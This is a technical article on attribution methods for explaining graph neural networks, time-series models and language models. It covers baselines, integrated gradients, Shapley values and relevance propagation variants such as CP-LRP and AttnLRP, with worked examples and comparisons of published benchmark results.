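# Explaining the predictions of graph neural networks, time-series models and language models by attribution

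## What attribution measures, and why graphs, time series and text need their own methods

Attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input for how much it contributed to the output. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review, the readings from a heart monitor or the bonds of a molecule. Engineers use the scores to find faults in a model, and people who rely on a model use them to justify decisions. A doctor, for instance, may want to know which region of a retinal scan led to a diagnosis. The methods became familiar in the 2010s as heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the pixels with the highest scores. Researchers have since applied them to text, time series (measurements in order of time) and graphs (nodes joined by edges). Several assumptions behind image heatmaps fail on these inputs, so the methods had to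 change.

### Target, units and baseline

Every score refers to one number that the model outputs, called the *target*, such as a class score, the probability of the next word or the probability of a whole answer. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) studied classifiers of film reviews and used the correct label as the target, even when the model predicted a different one. A negative score meant that a word pushed the model towards a mistake. If they had used the predicted label, the same word could have had a positive score.

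Researchers must also decide which units receive scores. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that token scores and word scores are not comparable unless the researcher states how tokens are grouped into words. In a graph, the units can be nodes, edges or the features attached to each node.

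The remaining choice is the *baseline*, a neutral input that represents the absence of a cause. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to a baseline. They reasoned that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For a model $f$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, an attribution is a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction, relative to $x'$. A black image is a common baseline for object recognition, and *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the empty string as an example for sentiment classification.

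An example from Sarpong and Commey shows that changing the baseline can change the attribution without making it wrong. The function is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input is (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients (explained below) credits each number with 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), it credits the second number with the full 1, because only that number differs from the baseline.

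### Four formulas

The plainest method is *leave-one-out*, also known as occlusion. One removes a single unit, runs the model again and records the change:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with unit $i$ deleted or set to its baseline value. Scoring an input of $n$ units takes $n$ extra runs. Li and colleagues applied the idea to three networks trained on film reviews, and words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" received the highest scores. The scores also revealed errors. The most accurate network did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" after the researchers erased "bonehead", which is usually an insult but is praise in this context.

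*Gradient times input* needs no removal. The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes by a tiny amount, and the score is

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input uses the slope at $x$ to make a straight-line estimate of how much the output would fall if $x_i$ went to zero. One backward pass through the network computes all the scores. For text, $x_i$ is an *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, and the token's score is the sum of the products over that list. The estimate fails where the function bends. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The input accounts for the whole rise in output from 0 at $x = 0$ to about 0.993 at $x = 1$, but the curve is nearly flat at $x = 1$, so the input gets a score of only about 0.034.

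*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects gradients all the way along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The method returns the full 0.993 on the flattening curve. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a sum over small steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

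The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline and add the units one at a time. Each unit changes the output when it arrives, by an amount that depends on which units came before it. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the units in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ for the set of all $n$ units,

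$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. These scores are also complete. They are hard to compute exactly because $n$ units have $2^n$ subsets, so beyond about twenty units practitioners usually estimate the average from a sample.

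The uniqueness theorems for Shapley values and integrated gradients support only limited conclusions. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) considered methods whose explanation is a sum of one score per unit. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the scores account for the whole output, absent units get a score of zero, and a unit's score never falls when the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much as before. But the theorem applies only once $v$ has been chosen, and choosing $v$ includes deciding what it means for a unit to be absent. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. They give four sets of conditions,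 each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a stated class of methods.

Two "unique" methods can also give contradictory results. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because the smaller input, $x_1$, determines the output along the entire path. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who report this example, concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

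Many attribution methods are closely related. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that each of 26 existing methods, including leave-one-out and Shapley methods, is defined by three choices: how to remove units, which model behaviour to track, and how to summarise the changes. Relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward layer by layer, does not fit this scheme.

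### The phrase "not good"

To see how the formulas apply to language, suppose that a sentiment model $f$ outputs positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for criticism, with f(nothing) = 0, f("good") = 2, f("not") = −0.5 and f("not good") = −2. The task is to explain the output of −2 for "not good".

Leave-one-out scores each word by subtracting the output without that word from the output for the full phrase, which is −2. Without "not" the output is 2, so "not" scores −2 − 2 = −4. Without "good" the output is −0.5, so "good" scores −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. The two scores should sum to −2, but they sum to −5.5.

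Each word's Shapley value is its average effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Not" changes the output by −0.5 when it comes first and by −4 when it comes second, an average of −2.25. "Good" changes the output by 2 when it comes first and by −1.5 when it comes second, an average of 0.25. These two scores do sum to −2.

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ in how they treat the interaction between the two words. Separately, the words contribute 2 and −0.5, which add up to 1.5. Together they contribute −2, so the interaction accounts for −3.5. Leave-one-out includes the full −3.5 in both words' scores, so it counts the interaction twice, while the Shapley value assigns half of it to each word.

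The word "good" raises the output by 2 on its own and lowers it by 1.5 after "not". These two large effects nearly cancel when averaged, which gives a score of 0.25. Anyone who saw only the list of scores would conclude that the word hardly mattered, since a word that the model ignored completely would have a similar score of 0. Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the total change in the output.

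The gradient methods need inputs that can take values between absent and present. Let $a$ and $b$ represent "not" and "good", each ranging from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and suppose the model's output is $f = -0.5a + 2b - 3.5ab$. Then gradient times input gives the same scores as leave-one-out, and integrated gradients gives the Shapley values. A real network may match this formula when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1 but differ from it in between, and the scores then no longer agree.

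Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, write that heatmaps over text assume, among other things, that different parts of the input contribute independently. An interaction between just two words violates this assumption.

### How three kinds of network turn input into output

A *recurrent network* processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step it computes a new state, a list of numbers $h$, from the previous state and the current input, for example as $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$. The learned quantities $W$, $U$ and $b$ are the same at every step. A final layer turns the last state into a prediction. An early reading can affect that prediction only through all the states in between, any of which may preserve, alter or erase its effect. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell with gates. These gates are multipliers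 between 0 and 1, recomputed at each step, that control how much enters the cell, stays there and leaves.

A *transformer*, the design behind current language models, handles the positions of a sequence in parallel. Each token starts as an embedding, and in every layer several attention heads mix information between positions. A head multiplies the matrix $X$ of token vectors by three learned matrices to obtain queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$. It then computes, in the notation of Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*,

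$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{Q K^{T}}{\sqrt{d_q}} \right) V$$

where $d_q$ is the length of a query vector. The softmax function exponentiates the numbers in a row and divides each by their total, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the *attention weights*. Each position receives a mixture of the value vectors, in proportion to its weights. A *residual connection* adds the result to the vector already at that position instead of overwriting it, so a token's own information can travel upward without passing through attention at all. A small network then transforms each position separately, with another residual connection around it. After the last layer, a language model applies one more softmax, across its whole vocabulary, to obtain the probability of each possible next token.

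A *graph neural network*, or GNN, updates each node's vector using its neighbours. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks each layer into three steps. The network first computes a message for each pair of nodes linked by an edge, using the relation between them and their current vectors, which are derived from node features. It then aggregates the messages arriving at each node, for instance by summing them, and finally combines the result with the node's previous vector. After $L$ layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes up to $L$ steps away. This neighbourhood, with its edges and features, is the node's *computation graph*, and it contains all the information from the graph that can influence the prediction at that node. To classify a whole molecule, the network pools the vectors of all its atoms.

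### What changes when the input is not an image

Unlike a pixel, which can be dimmed by half, a word is either in a sentence or not. Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero embedding as their baseline for text and acknowledge that it corresponds to no valid input. They defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. But the path that integrated gradients follows from this baseline to the input still passes through vectors that correspond to no word. Deleting the word avoids this but often makes the sentence ungrammatical. Both approaches may give the model an *off-distribution input*, one unlike its training data, and its output on such an input may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

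Edges are also either present or absent. Ying and colleagues were too sweeping when they argued that gradients suit such discrete inputs badly because a gradient can be very large but only over a very small interval. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a later comparison on ten real-world datasets in which plain gradient scores performed best overall.

The first difficulty with time series is defining what it means for a value to be missing. If a hospital model receives a patient's heart rate every minute, setting one reading to zero represents a stopped heart, not a missing reading. Replacing it with a reading from other patients may put a 75 among values around 140. Replacing it with a value predicted from the neighbouring minutes keeps the series realistic, but the model's output may then hardly change, because the neighbours carry nearly the same information.

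The last two options define $v(S)$ differently. One averages the output over replacement values drawn without regard to the remaining readings, and the other averages over values that fit those readings, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two agree in general only when the units are statistically independent, which successive heart rates are not. Covert and colleagues favour the second because only it is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Its critics raise a serious objection for anyone who wants to justify what a model did. They say it confuses association with causation, because a reading that the model never uses can receive credit merely for predicting one that it does use.

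The order of readings in a time series also complicates attribution. Deleting a reading and closing the gap shifts every later reading a minute earlier. The evidence for a prediction may also be a trend or a delay, which no single time step contains.

On a graph, a list of scores can be correct without showing how the edges connect. Ying and colleagues mention tasks in which an edge matters only when another path exists that completes a cycle with it. For example, a hypothetical classifier outputs 1 if all six bonds of a ring are present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each bond a score of 1, and the Shapley value gives each 1/6. Neither list shows that the bonds form a ring, which a chemist would want to know. Many graph methods therefore return an *explanatory subgraph*, the part of the graph that they present as responsible for the prediction.

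Images also let a viewer compare the heatmap with the picture, though this check is weaker than it seems. Chaszczewicz recounts an experiment in which researchers retrained image classifiers on random labels, so that they could only guess, and separately scrambled the weights of properly trained ones. Only two of the heatmap methods fully passed both tests. Most of the others still produced a sensible-looking digit for a network that had learned nothing about digits, although for some of them numerical comparisons revealed a difference that wasn't visible.

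Text allows some checking of this sort. In the translation system that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, the German "morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning", as expected. A highlighted subgraph or a stretch of sensor trace is much harder for a non-specialist to check. Knowing how the network should behave helps in those cases. The same researchers noticed that several atoms in a molecule network received identical scores despite having different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in the architecture.

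### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output, from its *plausibility*, which is how convincing it looks to people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it encourages unwarranted trust.

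They argue against judging faithfulness by eye because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the "right" evidence fail similarly because they record what a model should have used, while an explanation must also account for wrong predictions.

Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would explain how the model reached its prediction. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, and call for measuring the degree of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs,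 which is a more useful standard for anyone who has to defend a single decision.

Much of the research uses two measurable properties as proxies for faithfulness. A highlighted part is *sufficient* if it preserves the prediction on its own, and *necessary* if removing it changes the prediction. Work on text usually calls necessity comprehensiveness. A part can easily have one property without the other. In "not good", the word "not" is necessary, because removing it changes the output from −2 to 2, but it is hardly sufficient, because alone it yields only −0.5. Chaszczewicz discusses the reverse case, in which a GNN assigns a class to any graph that contains motif A or motif B. In a graph with both, each motif is sufficient but not necessary, so leave-one-out on whole motifs gives both a score of zero.

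The basic *deletion test* removes the units with the highest scores, runs the model again and records how far the target falls. If it falls further than it does when units are removed at random, that counts in favour of the scores, unless the damaged input is so far off-distribution that this alone explains the fall.

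## Gradients and relevance propagation through language models

The gradient of a language model's output on a single token is a vector. If the token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, backpropagation returns 4,096 slopes, but a heatmap needs one score. Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$ and $g_t = \partial f / \partial e_t$ for the gradient on it. Researchers usually take either the size of the gradient, known as its *norm*, or its dot product with the embedding, which is gradient times input:

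$$a_t = \lVert g_t \rVert_1 = \sum_k |g_{t,k}| \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_t = e_t \cdot g_t = \sum_k e_{t,k} \, g_{t,k}$$

The gradient's norm measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in the embedding, whatever their direction. It is never negative, so it can't separate a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding keeps the sign, but its positive and negative terms can cancel. For a token with the embedding (1, −2) and the gradient (3, 1.5), the L1 norm of the gradient is 4.5, but the dot product is 3 − 3 = 0, which makes the token look irrelevant even though the model is sensitive to it.

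Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested the plain gradient and gradient times input on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded the probability of the correct next token after replacing the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, and again after keeping only those tokens. Good scores should produce a large gap between the two results. For questions about a passage, the gap was 29.2 points for gradient times input, 1.8 for random scores and −3.3 for the plain gradient. For film reviews, the gaps were 1.7, 1.5 and 0.1, in the same order, so neither method did much better than random scores.

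Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttnLRP* that the noise in gradient-based scores comes from *gradient shattering*, in which a deep network's gradient can change erratically between nearly identical inputs.

### Integrated gradients on a sentence

Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, which smooths out some of the noise. For text, the user must first choose a baseline embedding, and the common choices represent a missing word in different ways. The all-zero embedding is the simplest, but it doesn't correspond to any token. The padding token, which fills short inputs up to a common length, is a real token, but models normally ignore it, so they may not have learned how to process it when it is visible. BERT, an older model trained to predict hidden words, also has a mask token. Using this token as the baseline compares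 the actual word with "some word that would fit here", which is closer to what people mean by leaving a word open. Most models that generate text have no mask token.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) left integrated gradients out of its comparison partly because the method's baseline has to be tuned, and a user who doesn't already know the right explanation has no correct answer to tune it against.

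The path from the baseline to the input raises a further problem because it usually moves all tokens at once. Halfway from a zero baseline, every word vector is half its normal length. Halfway from a mask baseline, each vector is the average of the word's vector and the mask's. Training never covered these points, but the gradients there count as much as those near the real sentence. The scores still add up to the correct total, but their division among the words may not reflect how the model treats real sentences.

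Normalisation layers, which rescale vectors to a standard size, can also make the path misleading. In models like Llama, the first attention layer receives almost the same vectors when the input is at 10% strength as when it is at full strength, and only the residual connection carries the difference. Much of the change in output may therefore occur in a short stretch of the path near the baseline, where a sum with few steps can miss it.

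In tests by Jantsch and colleagues, integrated gradients beat the other two gradient methods on all three datasets, with a gap of 61.6 on the passage questions. But averaging the attention weights from the last token did better than integrated gradients on all three.

### Relevance propagation and the epsilon rule

Relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and distributes it backward through the network. Each layer must pass on exactly what it received:

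$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = f(x)$$

Here $R_j^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $l$. This *conservation* rule is completeness applied at every layer. It leaves open how a neuron should divide its relevance among its inputs. For a linear layer, which computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the standard answer is the *epsilon rule*:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

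Each input to a neuron receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. Suppose a neuron has relevance 8 and two inputs that contributed 6 and −2, so that $z_j = 4$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the inputs receive relevance 12 and −4.

The small positive number $\varepsilon$ matters when contributions nearly cancel. If two contributions are 6 and −5.9, then $z_j = 0.1$, and without $\varepsilon$ the inputs receive 60 and −59 times the neuron's relevance. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ halves both figures, but half of the neuron's relevance is lost. The bias $b_j$ also absorbs some relevance. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged.

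You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that LRP scores equal leave-one-out scores in a purely linear network. Arras and colleagues prove that gradient times input follows the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ in any linear layer. LRP therefore differs from gradient times input only where researchers replace the rule that the gradient implies, and the dispute over transformers is about which replacements to make.

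That dispute began with recurrent networks. LRP dates from 2015 and was designed for image classifiers, which mostly add up weighted inputs. An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and the epsilon rule doesn't cover multiplication. In 2017 researchers proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. For example, a memory cell might keep 0.9 of an old value of 2 and admit 0.5 of a new value of 4, giving 1.8 + 2.0 = 3.8. If the cell's relevance is 3.8, the old value receives 1.8, the new value 2.0 and the gates nothing. A word that acts only by closing a gate therefore receives no relevance for doing so. A 2019 rule for customised LSTMs instead split the relevance equally between the signal and the gate. Later fixes to LRP for transformers used both ideas.

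### Why attention and normalisation break conservation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input fails to conserve relevance in two parts of a transformer. The first is *layer normalisation*, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling every number in the vector leaves the result practically unchanged, and so does halving them. Gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking the vector to zero, and by that measure the vector hardly matters. For inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ of the layer,

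$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left( 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} \right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the total survives. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel, and their sum no longer has much to do with the output.

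The second part is attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For a simple product $y = ab$, gradient times input gives $ab$ to each factor, twice the output in total. In an attention head the token vectors supply the content and also help to set the weights. Ali and colleagues derive the resulting error, assuming for simplicity that the vectors and matching scores average to zero under the attention weights:

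$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^{T} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The $x_i$ are the tokens that supply content, the $x'_j$ are the tokens that draw on it, and the $q_{:j}$ are the matching scores before the softmax. The last term is zero only if the matching scores are unrelated to the content that matters for the output, which is unlikely because the head computes them from that same content. On a transformer that Ali and colleagues trained to recognise digits, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output being explained.

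### Two repairs: CP-LRP and AttnLRP

The repair by Ali and colleagues, now known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. An output $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$ is then an ordinary weighted sum, and the usual rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij} \, x_i}{\sum_{i'} p_{i'j} \, x_{i'}} \, R(y_j)$$

CP-LRP also treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant. In practice, a programmer blocks the gradient at those two places and computes gradient times input as before.

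Ali and colleagues tested the repairs separately and together. They restored the words of a blanked-out film review in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose, with higher figures meaning a faster rise. On the SST-2 dataset, gradient times input scored 0.847 without the repairs, 0.855 with the attention repair, 0.907 with the normalisation repair and 0.908 with both, so nearly all of the gain came from the normalisation repair. The attention repair contributed more in a second test, which removed the lowest-scoring words first. The normalisation repair cut the error from 2.10 to 1.78, and adding the attention repair cut it to 1.56.

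Because CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant, queries and keys receive no relevance. If "not" changes a prediction by redirecting attention to a different word, CP-LRP assigns it no relevance for that effect, just as the LSTM rule assigned none to the gates.

AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, keeps the normalisation repair but splits the relevance of an attention output equally between weights and values. Let $A$ be the matrix of weights and $O = AV$ the output. Then

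$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2 \, O_{jp} + \varepsilon} \, R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2 \, O_{jp} + \varepsilon} \, R(O_{jp})$$

An equal split is also what the Shapley value gives for a product with a zero baseline. The weights' half then passes through the softmax to the matching scores $Z$:

$$R(Z_{ji}) = Z_{ji} \Big( R(A_{ji}) - A_{ji} \sum_k R(A_{jk}) \Big)$$

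A last equal split divides each score's relevance between the query and the key.

An attention head with two positions shows how CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ. Let the matching scores be 2 and 0, which give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and let the values be 3 and −1. The output is 2.64 − 0.12 = 2.52, and suppose its relevance is also 2.52. CP-LRP assigns 2.64 to the first value and −0.12 to the second. AttnLRP assigns the values half as much, 1.32 and −0.06, and sends the other 1.26 to the weights. The softmax rule turns this into 0.42 for the first matching score and 0 for the second. The query and the first key therefore receive 0.21 each, and the other 0.84 of the 1.26 is lost.

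Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance. A softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ at every position, so part of its output does not come from the input, and they assign the missing relevance to this hidden bias. They also found that earlier methods which forced total relevance to be conserved could become numerically unstable. Because of the loss, AttnLRP's token scores need not add up to the model's output.

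They evaluated the methods by removing tokens twice, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measuring the area between the two curves. On LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. The largest difference between the two repairs appeared on Mixtral 8x7b, a model that routes each token to a subset of its "expert" networks. AttnLRP's top-scoring token was in the correct answer to a question 96% of the time, against 50% for CP-LRP. Mixtral's additional gates and softmax steps probably explain the gap. This last test measures plausibility, since it assumes that the model relied on the passage a person would point to.

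LRP also scores the neurons inside a model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", AttnLRP identified a neuron in the small model Phi-1.5 that responds to text about cold. When the researchers switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons affect the output, but strongly amplifying a sweets neuron might have had that effect regardless of its relevance to the original prediction.

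*Revisiting LRP* (2025) notes that earlier versions of LRP also violate conservation by ignoring positional encodings, which represent each token's position in the input. Such failures are easy to miss. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found relevance in image transformers that collapsed to zero or grew several times over, while the heatmaps still highlighted the right object.

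### One function, two explanations

AttnLRP's equal split makes the relevances depend on how a network groups the factors of a product, as You and colleagues demonstrate with $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ and the inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24 with either grouping. A network that computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ first splits the 24 into 12 for the pair and 12 for $x_3$, then splits the pair's 12 into 6 and 6, so the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. A network that computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each input 8.

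The violated principle, which Sundararajan and colleagues call *implementation invariance*, is that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. This matters to anyone who uses an explanation to justify a decision, because an engineer could reorganise a model's calculations without changing any prediction, and the stated reasons for those predictions would change.

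You et al. tested this on two small attention networks for handwritten digits that shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, where an invariant method would have 1. Integrated gradients reached 1, but its scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance alone does not make a method agree with the effects of removal. These networks had no softmax. In a standard transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and prevents this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the problem affects real language models.

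Jantsch and colleagues propose a method that also works backward from the target. It makes the split explicit by giving the routes through queries, keys and values adjustable weights that add up to 1. In these terms, CP-LRP puts all the weight on values, while AttnLRP puts half on values and a quarter each on queries and keys, before the loss in the softmax. Their method achieved a gap of 74.8 on the passage questions, the best in their main comparison, but that comparison included neither version of LRP.

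### Which repair comes closer to leave-one-out?

You and colleagues also compared the two repairs on BERT models trained to classify film reviews, using short excerpts from SST and full reviews from IMDB. They correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out scores, obtained by hiding one token at a time. In deletion tests, they removed tokens in order from most to least relevant, and in the reverse order. A good method should produce a large gap between the two results.

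| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did on SST, and about equally well on IMDB. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on deletion tests, but their figures show only a slight lag on SST and none on IMDB. On SST, AttnLRP did better when the most relevant tokens were deleted first, and CP-LRP did better when the least relevant were. The gap between the two deletion orders was 0.04 larger for AttnLRP on SST, but larger for CP-LRP on IMDB. The SST difference is also small compared with the effect of minor changes to the method. When the researchers switched AttnLRP to the CP-LRP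 rule in one of BERT's twelve layers, the gap ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, depending on the layer.

Correlation with leave-one-out and the deletion test can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and the model outputs 2 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either word alone leaves the output at 2, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. A method that gives each word a score of 1 disagrees with leave-one-out but does very well in a deletion test, because removing its two top words lowers the output to 0. Correlation also depends on the size of the scores, whereas deletion uses only their order. These differences help explain how leave-one-out could have less than half of CP-LRP's deletion gap on IMDB. Another difference is that the IMDB deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removed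 single tokens.

You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to its softmax rule, which uses the slope at the current matching scores. When several scores are large but similar, that slope is a poor guide to the effect of removing one token. Bypassing the softmax in only the last six layers raised the correlation on SST from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above full CP-LRP, while bypassing it in only the first six raised it to 0.29. These results come from one small, older model, and hiding tokens may have produced off-distribution inputs.

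### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested attribution methods on subject-verb agreement, where the subject determines the correct verb form. They collected about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They attributed the model's score for the verb form it predicted minus its score for the other form. For sentences where the model chose the correct form, they checked whether each method highlighted the subject, which an automatic parser had identified.

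The tests covered both versions of LRP, two gradient scores and ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit splits the final vector into each layer's contributions. It traces the contributions that came through attention back to the tokens, but doesn't trace those from the other small networks any further. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
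|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The best method depends on the model family. AttnLRP performs best on Llama 3.2 and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. The plain gradient norm ties with AttnLRP on the smaller BERT but is close to chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues say they cannot yet explain these differences, since the architectures share most of their components. A user therefore can't assume that a method validated on one model will work on another.

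The results also depended on the measure. On a test that required positive scores for subject tokens and zero or negative scores for all others, most methods did worse than random guessing. The researchers concluded that this was a poor test because other words can legitimately support the correct verb. Even the main measure assumes that a model that got the verb right used the subject to do so. The nouns between the subject and verb make this more likely by removing one easy shortcut, but they don't guarantee it.

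### Second derivatives

All these methods rely on slopes or on local linear approximations, and a slope can be zero where a larger change would matter. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second derivatives, which measure how the slope itself changes. For a token $i$ and a predicted token $x_T$, the score is

$$a_i = M_i \, (\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

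The factor $M_i$ estimates how much information flows from token $i$ to the prediction, using attention weights combined across layers and the sizes of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures curvature, estimated from the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. $I_i$ is a form of leave-one-out that measures how much the whole next-token distribution changes when token $i$ is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5. None of the terms can be negative, so HETA can't show that a word made the prediction less likely.

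Adding curvature to gradient times input helps only to a limited extent. For the flattening curve $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the second-order term raises the estimate from 0.034 to 0.12, but the true value is 0.993. The estimate stays far too low because curvature, like the gradient, is a local property. The $S_i$ defined by Pramanik and colleagues also covers only the curvature within a token's own embedding. In the formula for "not good", $-0.5a + 2b - 3.5ab$, the interaction appears only in the mixed derivative, so $S_i$ is zero for both words.

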